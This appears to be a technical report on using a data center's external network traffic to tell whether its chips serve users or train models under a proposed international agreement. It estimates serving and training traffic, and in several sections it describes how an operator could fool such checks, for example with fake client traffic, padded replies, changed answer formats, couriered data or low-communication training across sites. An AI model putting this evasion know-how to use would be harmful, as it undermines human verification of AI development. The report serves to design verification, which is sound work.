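# External User Traffic and North-South Bandwidth as Evidence of Inference Serving

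## Training, inference and the network boundary of a data center

External user traffic is the data that passes between a data center and its outside customers. Offering an AI model to the public requires far more of this traffic than training a new one, because requests have to come in and answers have to go out. Inspectors might therefore be able to infer whether the chips at a site are answering users or training a model by measuring the data that crosses the site's network boundary. This test is appealing largely because it would not require access to the operator's code or the model.

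The models are mostly language models. Each consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights: chips run through a very large body of text, compare the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference uses the finished weights to produce an answer. Both training and inference process text as tokens, units of about four characters of English, and run on AI accelerators, chips that specialize in parallel arithmetic.

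External inference answers customers' requests, while internal inference serves the developer's own purposes: evaluating a model, running coding agents for the staff, or generating rollouts, the practice attempts from which a model learns in some kinds of training. Because rollouts are inference used in training, the two categories overlap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes an "enhancement" stage between training and deployment, in which developers refine a trained model on a smaller data set, sometimes with reinforcement learning.

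### Why an agreement might treat them differently

Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and new dangers are likely to appear first in the most capable ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore use the size of a training run as a proxy for risk. They call the proxy imprecise and expect it to weaken, since refining existing models or running inference on them may also become dangerous. But switching off every AI chip would cause great losses if the models already in use support valuable or critical services. An agreement could instead cap training and let companies keep serving their existing models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for such agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four specify a strict ceiling on the computation in a training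 run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Whether existing services could keep running during a slowdown depends heavily on verification. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that better verification tools would let them turn back on.

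In any such scheme, the operator is the prover, who makes a claim about a site, and the inspector is the verifier, who checks it. Here, the claim is that the site serves customers and does not train models.

### One request and one training step

When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, the request crosses the internet and enters the data center. Data entering the site is called ingress, and data leaving it is called egress. A gateway, the server that receives user requests, passes the question to a load balancer, which picks an available inference server. The chips there process the whole question at once and then generate the answer token by token. Many services stream the answer, sending it in small pieces as the model produces it. They wrap each piece in formatting data, so more bytes leave the site than the text alone would need.

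Network engineers call data that crosses the boundary between the data center and the outside world north-south traffic. Data that moves between machines inside the data center is east-west traffic. Strictly speaking, bandwidth is the maximum rate at which a connection can carry data, though people often use the word for the actual rate.

A large AI site usually has two internal networks. The front-end network connects clients, gateways, load balancers and inference servers, and the back-end network connects accelerators to one another. *Inference Requirements*, design guidance from the network-equipment maker Juniper, associates training with large volumes of chip-to-chip traffic on the back end, and inference mainly with requests and responses on the front end. Some front-end traffic is east-west, such as a message from a gateway to an inference server in the same building, because it never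 crosses the data center's network boundary. Inference can also generate back-end traffic. Scher and Thiergart point out that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, does not fit at 16-bit precision on a server with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators. Several servers must therefore exchange data to produce a single answer.

A training step looks quite different. Scher and Thiergart work through one for the same Llama model, which Meta trained mostly on groups of 128 accelerators, each group holding a full copy of the model. In one step a group reads 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 278 kilobytes of text under their conservative encoding. That text is normally on site already, because the operator has copied it in before or during the run (staging). About six seconds later the group has computed its gradients, one number for each of the 405 billion weights indicating how to adjust it.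 The group must then send about 812 gigabytes of gradients to be averaged with the other groups' gradients, and receive an average of the same size. Each group therefore sends roughly three million times as many bytes of gradients as it reads of text (own calculation from their figures, which assume no compression).

If all the groups of chips are in one building, none of the heavy traffic between them crosses the data center's boundary. The outside connection carries the data set, software updates and perhaps an occasional checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. But low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately and synchronize only occasionally, make it practical to train across several sites. Some gradient traffic then becomes north-south.

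### The argument from bandwidth

In its strongest form, the argument is that serving requires continuing external traffic because every answer has to leave the data center to reach a customer, and no engineering technique can remove that need. A training run can continue for weeks with the outside connection nearly idle once the operator has loaded the training data onto the site. A site with heavy two-way traffic that rises and falls with its customers' day should therefore be serving, while a site with hardly any external traffic should not be. A verifier could sharpen the comparison with the external-to-internal ratio, which is north-south bytes divided by east-west bytes over the same period and should be higher for serving than for training.

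A site that sends almost no data out is almost certainly not serving many outside customers, whatever its operator declares. Heavy traffic is weaker evidence that a site is serving customers, and serving customers is weaker evidence still that it is not also training models.

### Where the idea comes from

Different sources have made parts of this argument, but none makes all of it. Heim and colleagues discuss what cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power, can learn about their customers' work without reading their code or data. They describe workload classification, which means deciding from observable properties whether a job is, for instance, large-scale training or inference. They expected frontier training in 2024 to be distinguishable by its tens of thousands of accelerators, the fairly constant use of those accelerators, characteristic patterns of communication between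 and within machines, and "limited outbound/inbound communication to external networks, such as the Internet" during the run.

That last phrase is the closest they come to the bandwidth test, and they offer it as an expectation, without citing a measurement. The best accuracy they quote is 95%, for distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. That classifier used data from inside the machines, and they caution that such results may not carry over to frontier workloads in commercial use. Their appendix of observable attributes lists bandwidth between servers and within servers, but not traffic with the outside.

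Another limitation is that Heim and colleagues describe a single workload, while an inspector has to assess a whole site. If training workloads have little external traffic, then a workload with heavy external traffic is probably not training. This reasoning fails for a data center that runs many workloads at once, because half of its chips could serve the public and generate heavy traffic while the other half train.

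Heim and colleagues also discuss external traffic in relation to compute accounting, the estimation of how much computing a customer has used. Providers already meter ingress and egress and sometimes bill for them. The amounts, timing and outside endpoints can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in a training run or a deployment, which is quite different from finding customers. Heim and colleagues recognize that a customer might alter its external traffic as a disguise, but they argue that disguises reduce efficiency, perhaps enough to deter their use when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. That argument looks weak for external traffic, because sending extra bytes over an internet connection need waste very little of the expensive chip time that a deliberately slow algorithm would.

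A cloud provider and its customer are separate companies, but many developers run their own data centers. Heim and colleagues warn that in those cases provider and developer may have reason to collude, so a regulator may need to inspect directly. Scher and Thiergart start from a harder case, in which a well-resourced state backs the operator.

They do propose a bandwidth test, and call it promising, but by "external" bandwidth they mean bandwidth out of a pod, a group of around 128 chips, to anything beyond it, including the next rack. A pod doing inference exchanges only tokens with the rest of the world, whereas a pod in an ordinary large training run must exchange gradients, which they estimate need about 1.5 million times the bandwidth. They would therefore cap each pod's outside connection, at an illustrative one megabit per second in each direction, so that text inference could continue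 but large-scale training would become impractically slow.

If the boundary is drawn around the whole data center instead of a pod, the expected traffic pattern reverses. Gradients now stay inside the boundary while tokens leave it, so serving should produce more external traffic than training. Low external bandwidth therefore supports a claim of inference in the pod test but undermines it in the site test, and evidence in favor of pod limits does not support reading a site's internet traffic. Pod limits also physically obstruct the forbidden activity, while a traffic reading only offers evidence about it.

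Scher and Thiergart write that joint monitoring of data entering and leaving a data center may be desirable because it can reduce the risk of someone improperly moving model weights, but they leave it out of scope in that discussion. They also list network activity among the high-level measures that an inspector could use to recognize an approved workload. The inspector would record these measures while reviewing the code and later check that the readings still match. They consider many high-level measures easy to fake without such a baseline, for example by running training 20% slower so that it resembles inference.

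Koopmanschap and Barten give the most skeptical assessment. They argue that the distinctive traffic of a training cluster stays on its internal network, where an outside observer cannot see it. The traffic that does cross the boundary (data set downloads, library updates, checkpoint uploads) is "modest and intermittent" and gives a weak signal at best. An operator can remove even that signal by disconnecting the training network from the outside or by routing the traffic through standard channels. Their reasoning is qualitative, and they do not estimate the size of site at which the method stops working.

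Koopmanschap and Barten, however, address the problem of finding hidden sites. The operator of a secret training cluster can defeat an intelligence agency's search by suppressing the cluster's traffic. Here the verifier already knows the site and disputes only its use. A site that sends out almost nothing cannot be serving millions of people as claimed, so a dishonest operator has to generate traffic. For known sites, Koopmanschap and Barten describe a much more extensive regime, with inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running of declared workloads, and they expect it to suffice.

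Part of their objection still applies in this setting. If training adds so little to a site's external traffic, a site that both trains and serves may look the same from outside as one that only serves.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Heavy user traffic at a site does not by itself rule out training there. That conclusion would depend on at least three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

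Traffic best supports the most modest claim, that **some serving occurs**. It does not prove it, because the requests might come from a fake client, a source that looks like an outside customer but acts for the operator, and the replies might be padding that no model wrote. A verifier can get stronger evidence from a network tap, which copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, and from replay, which means running a recorded request again to check that the declared model produces the recorded answer.

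To check a claim that most of a site is serving inference, the verifier must convert bytes into tokens and tokens into chip time, then compare the result with the site's chip capacity. Genuine traffic from a small part of the site proves little about the rest. Internal inference makes the conversion harder because it can occupy many chips and send nothing to customers. Scher and Thiergart think frontier models in an international setting are much more likely to run only inside the organizations that build them, so this may be the normal case under an agreement. An honest operator of a site used for internal inference would fail a test based on user traffic.

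**No training occurs.** Traffic cannot show this directly, because chips that train on staged data need not send anything out. A verifier can rule out a forbidden run at the site only if verified serving takes up so much of its capacity that the remainder could not carry one out. How small the remainder must be depends on the ceiling in the agreement. Suppose the verifier has somehow established that 95% of the capacity of a site with 100,000 H100 chips goes to serving, which leaves the equivalent of 5,000 chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At that rate, the remaining 5,000 would need about three years to reach 10^26 operations, but only about eleven days to reach 10^24, the strictest of the ceilings above (own calculation).

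## How much traffic serving users creates

How much data a site sends out when it serves a language model depends on three quantities:

egress in bytes per second = number of chips × tokens per second per chip × bytes per token

An inspector can count the chips. How fast each chip generates tokens depends on the model and the hardware, and the two estimates below differ by a factor of five. The number of bytes per token varies much more, by a factor of about 200 between the most compact format and the bulkiest one researchers have measured. Most of the uncertainty about a site's egress therefore comes from how the operator packages its answers.

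### A site with 100,000 GPUs

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates how much data a proposed device for hashing a site's traffic would have to handle. It applies the formula to a site with 100,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator, and assumes that each GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second, or 200 million in total. At about 200 bytes per token, the site sends out 40 gigabytes (GB) per second. That would fill a little over three of the 100-gigabit links that the paper describes as typical at the edge of a data center (own calculation).

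The figure of 2,000 tokens comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported about 14,800 tokens per second for a server with eight GPUs, or 1,850 per GPU. Those servers only generate answers, while others process the prompts. Applying their speed to all 100,000 GPUs leaves none to process prompts and allows no idle time at night, so a real site with the same hardware and model would generate fewer tokens.

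### What a streamed answer contains

The 200 bytes come from the format in which OpenAI streams answers to developers' programs. Each piece of the answer is sent in a small record written in JSON, a text format that labels every value. The record holds the new piece of text, an identifier for the response, the type of object, the time of creation, the name of the model and a code for the system's configuration. It also has fields, usually empty, for token probabilities and the reason the answer ended. The next record repeats nearly everything except the new text. In the example that Cankaya and colleagues print, the new text is "Hello", which takes up five of the record's 223 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks (own count).

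Services accept this waste because users like to see an answer appear right away. Cankaya and colleagues call their estimate a "pessimistic upper bound" because an operator could put several tokens in a record, put several records in a network packet, or compress the stream.

Services can send more than this, however. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports measurements made for 3GPP, which sets mobile network standards. Streamed answers took 398 to 440 bytes per output token, even though each piece carried about 3.3 tokens on average. The tested services evidently put much more metadata around each piece than the OpenAI example does. These counts exclude the bytes added by encryption and network protocols. At these per-token rates, the same 100,000 GPUs would send 80 to 88 GB per second (own calculation).

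### Why another estimate is a hundred times lower

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate the traffic of a much smaller unit, a node of 72 GPUs running the model DeepSeek-R1. They assume 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token, which gives about 1.4 megabytes (MB) per second for the node. This is 20 kilobytes (kB) per second for each GPU, compared with 400 kB in the estimate by Cankaya and colleagues. The figure is lower because Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume chips five times as fast but only a hundredth as many bytes per token (own calculation).

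At the same speed of 2,000 tokens per second, two bytes per token would give the 100,000-GPU site an egress of 0.4 GB per second instead of 40. Cankaya and colleagues made their estimate to size equipment that must not fail under the heaviest load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin made theirs to test whether a cap on the bandwidth between groups of chips, like the one Scher and Thiergart suggest, would leave enough bandwidth for inference, so they needed to know the least traffic that inference requires.

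Two bytes per token is close to the practical minimum without further compression. A model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, typically of around 200,000 entries, so identifying one takes about 18 bits, slightly more than two bytes. In an experiment Bouazizi describes, a program converted video into tokens before sending it and used 2.2 to 2.5 bytes per token, including packet overhead. Chat services normally send text instead, which takes about four bytes per token in English before any overhead.

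The table compares formats at the same rate of 200 million tokens per second. Rows without a source are this report's calculations, which assume the 223-character record and four bytes of text per token.

| Format of the answer | Bytes per output token | Egress of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Streamed, as measured by Bouazizi | 398–440 | 80–88 GB/s |
| Streamed, one token per record (Cankaya and colleagues) | 200 | 40 GB/s |
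| Streamed, ten tokens per record | about 26 | about 5 GB/s |
| Token numbers in a single list, not streamed (Bouazizi) | about 6 | 1.2 GB/s |
| Text answer of 400 tokens in a single record | about 4.5 | 0.9 GB/s |
| Compact token codes (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 2 | 0.4 GB/s |

The operator chooses the format and can change it with a software update. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting about ten tokens in each record for security, and expect that users would hardly notice. That change would cut their figure of 40 GB per second to about 5 GB per second without reducing the chips' workload. A verifier who doesn't know the format therefore can't estimate the number of tokens from the number of bytes to within a factor of ten.

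### Whether prompts are negligible

Cankaya and colleagues leave prompts out of their storage estimate as "negligible". They argue that a prompt arrives as a single object, so it avoids the packaging that surrounds each output token. With that packaging, an output token takes about 200 times as much space as a prompt token, so answers would still take about ten times as much space as prompts even if prompts contained 20 times as many tokens.

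That division counts each input token as a single byte. English text takes about four bytes per token, so the 20 input tokens take about 80 bytes and the output token takes 200. Ingress is then about 40% of egress, which is not negligible. Bouazizi reports slightly higher measurements of 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per input token, which would put the 20 input tokens at 88 to 108 bytes. Elsewhere in their paper, Cankaya and colleagues make the weaker assumption that egress is at least of the same order of magnitude as ingress, which holds well for streamed chat.

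At four bytes per input token and 200 bytes per output token, ingress exceeds egress when there are more than 50 input tokens for each output token. If the service does not stream and each output token takes only 4.5 bytes, ingress exceeds egress at a ratio of just over one (own calculation).

### Measured ratios of input to output

Real services passed that lower threshold long ago. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests for hundreds of models to the providers that run them. The average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average answer from about 150 to 400, so the ratio of prompt tokens to answer tokens rose from about 10 to about 15. Programming requests, which routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, accounted for most of the growth in prompt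 length.

An independent data set gives almost the same ratio. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers all 6.1 billion text requests that an inference platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026. They involved 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens, a ratio of about 14 to one. Over the year, the median prompt stayed in the thousands of tokens, while the median answer fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. A growing share of calls also did not use streaming, which reduces the packaging data sent with each answer. Both changes reduce egress, so a site could lose much of its outgoing traffic without losing any customers.

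An average OpenRouter request, with 6,000 tokens in and 400 out, brings about 24 kB into the site. The answer takes 80 kB if the service streams it one token at a time and about 1.8 kB if it sends it all at once (own calculation). The same exchange can therefore be mostly egress or almost entirely ingress, depending on how the service sends the answer.

Coding agents have far higher ratios of input to output tokens. An agent works in a loop: the model requests a tool call, such as a command that runs a test, and the agent's software runs it on the user's computer, then sends the result back to the model together with everything that came before. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The models processed 54.9 billion input tokens and generated 187 million,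 a ratio of 294. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* that agents make tens to hundreds of model calls per task and that the context each call carries keeps growing, so input piles up.

At 294 input tokens per output token, a site would receive about 1,200 bytes for each 200 it sent, so ingress would be six times egress. With the bytes per token that Bouazizi reports, ingress would still be three to four times egress (own calculation).

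### When the conversation stays on the site

That calculation assumes that the whole conversation crosses the boundary at every step, as it does with ordinary web requests. An InfoQ article describes coding sessions of 10 to 50 or more turns in which the software resends the entire growing context each time, until a single request reaches hundreds of kilobytes. The site may avoid most of the computing by caching the results of its earlier work on the same text. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, caches supplied 95.7% of the input tokens. But this caching saves only computing, because the user's machine still has to send the text.

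In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a connection mode that removes this repetition. According to its developer guide, the software sends only the new items and a reference to the previous response. This could greatly reduce ingress. Of the 54.9 billion input tokens in the coding sessions, only 2.3 billion were not in the cache, and most of those were old text that had dropped out of it. New input comes to roughly three tokens for each output token, or about 12 bytes against 200 (own calculation from the reported totals).

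| Workload | Input tokens per output token | Ingress for each 200 bytes of egress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, earlier average | 10 | 40 bytes |
| OpenRouter, late 2025 | 15 | 60 bytes |
| Inference platform, April 2025 to April 2026 | 14 | 57 bytes |
| Coding agents that resend everything | 294 | about 1,200 bytes |
| Coding agents that send only new input | about 3 | about 12 bytes |

*Own calculation, at four bytes per input token and 200 bytes per streamed output token.*

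The last two rows describe the same sessions and nearly the same work for the chips, but ingress differs by a factor of about 100. If an inspector sees a site's ingress collapse, the site may have lost customers or changed its protocol.

Agents also do not always send more than they receive. Bouazizi measured a personal-assistant agent that ran on a local machine and called a model and tools over the internet. It sent 176 kB and received 354 kB per turn, even though its requests included the accumulated context. Some of the received data came from tools, so the model returned less than 354 kB. Coding agents may differ mainly because their contexts are much longer.

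### Computing that sends little or nothing out

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide it from the user. The chips generate these tokens like any others. In the Codex sessions, 36.8 million of the 90.1 million output tokens (41%) were reasoning. If no reasoning tokens left the site, the average egress per generated token would fall from 200 bytes to 118 (own calculation).

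Reasoning hidden from users can still leave the site. Logs that Zhu and colleagues gathered from developers' computers contained the reasoning text in encrypted form, so providers had evidently sent it. A single encrypted block needs much less packaging than a stream of separate tokens, but it still adds traffic. Whether reasoning counts toward egress therefore depends on the provider, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell which bytes in an encrypted connection are reasoning.

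Reasoning also introduces pauses. In tests Bouazizi describes, a reasoning model on a local server took 15 seconds on average to complete a response. The first piece of the answer arrived after 6.5 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for an ordinary streamed chat. For over a third of the reasoning model's response time, the chips were presumably busy while the server sent almost nothing.

Published ratios of prompt length to answer length can mislead because the answer may include reasoning tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues count these tokens as part of the answer and think the tokens explain most of the growth in answer length. The ratio of prompt length to visible answer length at OpenRouter must therefore be higher than 15.

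Batch jobs reduce egress further. A customer might submit a million documents to be labeled and collect the results in a file hours later. The service doesn't need to stream the results, so the packaging that makes up most of a chat service's egress nearly disappears. If each document has several thousand tokens and each label only a few, most of the computing goes to reading the documents, which shows up only in ingress. A test based on heavy egress would barely detect this work, even though it serves a genuine external user.

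Compression should narrow the size gap between formats because it shrinks the bulkiest format most. Consecutive records in a stream are nearly identical, so a standard compression program could remove most of the repetition, while a compact list of token codes has little left to remove. None of these studies measures how much the gap narrows.

### Images, audio and video

Images and audio take many more bytes than text. They leave the data center when the model generates them and enter it when the model analyzes them. The measurements come from the user's side of the connection, so an upload is ingress at the data center and a download is egress.

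*MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with models from three providers. Industry reports describe generative AI traffic as 74% download and 26% upload, but in these sessions the download share ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the kind of content and the stage of the exchange. Questions about a picture produced a large upload and a short text answer, and requests for a picture produced the reverse. A coding agent given a single task made 24 requests over 15 minutes, and apart from one large file, its answers arrived more slowly than streamed chat.

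The range is even wider in the measurements Bouazizi analyzes. Image generation returned roughly 13,000 bytes for each byte of the request (own calculation from the reported ratio). Questions about a video clip required about 300 bytes of upload for each byte of the answer, and 915 in an additional run. Each of those requests brought about 1.3 MB into the site.

Traffic per unit of computing also depends on the type of output. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran text, image and video generation on a small cluster of four GPUs. At one request every two seconds, image generation peaked at about 700 kB per second, close to their proposed limit of 1 MB, while text stayed far below it. If that rate held throughout, each picture would take about 1.4 MB, as much as 7,000 streamed tokens at 200 bytes each (own calculation). Video produced less traffic than images because, although a five-second clip is a larger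 file, it takes so much longer to generate that the network carries little traffic between clips. A site full of GPUs generating video could therefore be busy serving real customers and still have modest egress.

For voice assistants, only a rough estimate is possible. If compressed speech takes 32 kilobits per second and the assistant speaks 150 words a minute, or about 3.3 tokens per second, each token of speech takes about 1,200 bytes, six times the figure for streamed text (own calculation). The user's speech takes just as much bandwidth in the other direction, so a voice service's inbound and outbound traffic would be fairly balanced.

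### Comparison with published token volumes

The 100,000-GPU site would generate about 17 trillion output tokens a day. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) puts OpenRouter's volume in November 2026 at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, but OpenRouter's totals normally include prompts. If the ratio of input to output is still about 15, only some 1.6 trillion of those tokens are output. At 200 bytes per output token and four bytes per input token, OpenRouter's providers would together have 3.6 GB per second of egress and 1.1 GB per second of ingress. The hypothetical site would thus send out about 11 times as much as all of these many providers combined send in answer to OpenRouter's requests (own calculation).

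Aubakirova and Midha (2025) report that OpenAI's entire API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models, averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in 2025, when OpenRouter had just passed one trillion. At the same ratio, that implies egress of about 1.2 GB per second. OpenRouter has since grown about 25-fold. If OpenAI's API has grown as fast, which is only a guess, its egress would now be around 30 GB per second across all its data centers (own calculation).

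40 GB per second is conceivable for one of the world's largest AI services as a whole, but probably far too high for a single site. An inspector who expected that much from 100,000 GPUs would wrongly suspect many honest operators. Expecting only 0.4 GB per second would be too lenient if the site streams its answers in the usual way, because 1,000 GPUs could produce that much at 200 bytes per token (own calculation).

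## How much traffic training and internal inference create

A site with 100,000 GPUs that only served customers would send out 0.4 to 40 GB per second, depending mostly on how it packaged its answers. External traffic can distinguish serving from training only if a training site stays clearly below that range. The usual reason to expect this, that training needs little external traffic beyond staging, is roughly true for a language model that trains on text in a single data center. It is less true for models that train on video, and false when several sites share a training run.

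### Staging text and video

Meta trained Llama 4 on 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as Llama 3, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. At four bytes each, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to about 60 terabytes (TB). Spread evenly over a 90-day run, that is about 8 MB per second, roughly a fiftieth of the lowest serving estimate and a five-thousandth of the highest. Llama 4's data would need about 15 MB per second over the same period (own calculation).

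But operators have no reason to spread the transfer out. One 100-gigabit link can bring in 60 TB in 80 minutes (own calculation). A courier could also deliver the data on a few hard drives, in which case it would not appear in any network measurement. Later runs can reuse the same copy, which matters because, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out, a significant amount of chip use goes to experiments rather than final training runs.

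Video takes far more space. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) reports that the model can process up to three hours of video. Developers seldom say how many bytes of video they train on, but if we assume a data set of 10 petabytes (PB), it would hold about 4.4 million hours at five megabits per second. Staging it over 90 days would take about 1.3 GB per second, three times the lowest serving estimate (own calculation).

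All of that traffic is ingress, though. A site that stages video receives a lot of data and sends almost nothing back, so an inspector who measures the two directions separately would not mistake it for a chat service. Its traffic looks more like that of a service that labels documents or answers questions about video clips.

Staging is also uneven. In *AI as a New Traffic Type*, a post for the network-equipment maker Cisco, Teixeira writes that operators often move training data in batches, with peaks of five to ten times the average traffic. For the 10 PB data set, such peaks would reach 6 to 13 GB per second (own calculation).

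A site may take in more than the finished data set. Microsoft's Fairwater AI data centers have a separate building with exabytes of storage and millions of processor cores for preparing training data, according to Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing sites. An exabyte is 1,000 PB. With so much storage, an operator can stage data months before a run, and an inspector who arrives later will see no staging traffic. But an operator might also bring in raw material and filter it on site. Filling one exabyte in 90 days would take about 129 GB per second, more than three times the egress of a site that streams chat (own calculation).

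### Checkpoints and finished models

Training sites also send data out. During a run, the operator regularly saves checkpoints so that the run can restart after a failure, and it may want copies in another building. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 1.34 TB at two bytes each. Restarting a run also requires the optimizer's state, the running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to move each weight. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) puts the data that a new copy of a model needs before it can join a run at three times the size of the model's parameters. For DeepSeek-R1 that is about 4 TB, or more if the operator stores the values at higher precision.

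Sending such a checkpoint off site once a day would average 47 MB per second. Sending one every hour would average 1.1 GB per second, which is above the lowest serving estimate (own calculation). Few operators would need hourly off-site copies, and an operator that wanted to keep its traffic low could store every checkpoint on site, since an exabyte holds about 250,000 of them.

The operator must copy a finished model to each site that will serve it. Copying DeepSeek-R1, which is 1.34 TB, over a 100-gigabit link would take less than two minutes (own calculation). The training site would show a burst of outbound traffic, and each serving site would show a burst of inbound traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that loading a model moves data in only one direction, whereas training exchanges data in both. Honest serving sites will therefore show large inbound bursts whenever the operator updates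 a model, and these bursts are not evidence of training.

### Training across several sites

Google has trained models across data centers for years. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company trained Gemini Ultra on accelerators in multiple data centers. Groups of chips in different buildings held copies of the model and averaged their gradients at every step. For Gemini 2.5, Google linked several groups of 8,960 chips in the same way, and the run spent 93% of its time making useful progress, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). The figure for the first Gemini, a smaller run, was 97%.

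Other operators have followed, mainly because a single location can't supply enough electricity. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reports that power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centers. The site in these estimates is about that size, so a frontier developer might well train on several like it at once.

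Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that training such models now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". The company's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. A dedicated optical network joins them so they can work on the same training job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. Microsoft also designed the sites to be able to switch between training and serving customers.

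Meta's links are larger still. Meta (2025) reported that the connection between one pair of AI sites had twice the capacity of the global backbone the company had built over the previous ten years. One pair of fibers carries 51.2 terabits per second, 160 times the highest estimate of the whole site's serving traffic (own calculation). In February, Meta (2026) described connections of 16 to 48 petabits per second between pairs of regions. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) report in *OCP Summit 2026* that the company has also built regional backbones for even longer distances.

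Smaller companies can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart into a single cluster over 12 strands of fiber.

These disclosures give the capacity of the links, not the traffic on them, so the traffic has to be calculated. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.34 TB of gradients per training step, at two bytes per weight, and consider ten seconds a reasonable step length. If two sites each hold a copy of the model and exchange gradients at every step, each site sends and receives about 134 GB per second. With eight sites in a ring, a common way to average gradients, each would handle about 235 GB per second in each direction (own calculation, using a formula from Douillard and colleagues).

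Training split between two sites sends out more than three times as much traffic as the highest estimate for streamed chat. An inspector who treated heavy traffic as a sign of serving would therefore mistake this training for serving. The amount of traffic depends on the size of the model and how long each training step takes. It does not depend directly on the number of chips, because the chips within a site can average their gradients before sending anything to the other site.

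Whether an inspector sees this traffic depends on which cables count as the boundary. Meta runs one network from its data centers to the points where it connects with outside carriers, and another between the data centers. Measuring only the first would miss the gradients sent between data centers. A large link between sites also doesn't prove that the operator is training, since Meta (2026) says that its clusters across several regions may train or serve models.

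### How low-communication training works

The 134 GB per second assumes that the sites exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, avoids this. Each group of chips starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data. It then trains alone for a set number of steps, adjusting its copy of the weights as in ordinary training. At the end, each group calculates how far its weights have moved:

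change in one group = weights at the last synchronization − weights now

The groups average these changes. A second optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the shared weights, with momentum, which means that it also carries forward part of earlier updates. Every group receives the new weights and starts another round. The exchange is as large as one ordinary gradient exchange but happens much less often, so for two sites the average traffic is:

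bytes per second in each direction = weights × bytes per weight ÷ (steps between synchronizations × seconds per step)

If a model with 671 billion weights synchronizes every 500 steps, average traffic falls from 134 to about 0.27 GB per second, close to the lowest serving estimate. The full 1.34 TB would cross the boundary about every 83 minutes. The transfer takes under two minutes over a single 100-gigabit link, so even if the chips sat idle during it, they would lose about 2% of their time (own calculation). An operator could therefore train across two sites with an internet connection that would look modest for a large data center.

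Later versions remove the bursts. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them one after another while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues developed at Google, uses a central program that collects the fragments without waiting for every group, so one failed or slow site does not stop the others. The team used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was in transit at every step. An inspector would see a steady flow in both directions instead of a spike every hour or so.

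Their settings also show that synchronizing only every 500 steps may be optimistic. Synchronizing every 24 steps would average 5.6 GB per second for the 671-billion-weight model. Sending four-bit numbers, an option they consider, would reduce this to 1.4 GB per second (own calculation). Both figures are within the range for serving.

The method hardly affected quality in tests. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens by eight groups, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for conventional training. The researchers also trained a model with 12 billion weights on groups spread across the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's summary of the work (Douillard, 2026), says this run used connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, or about 0.25 to 0.6 GB per second. Conventional training over the same distances was too slow to be usable.

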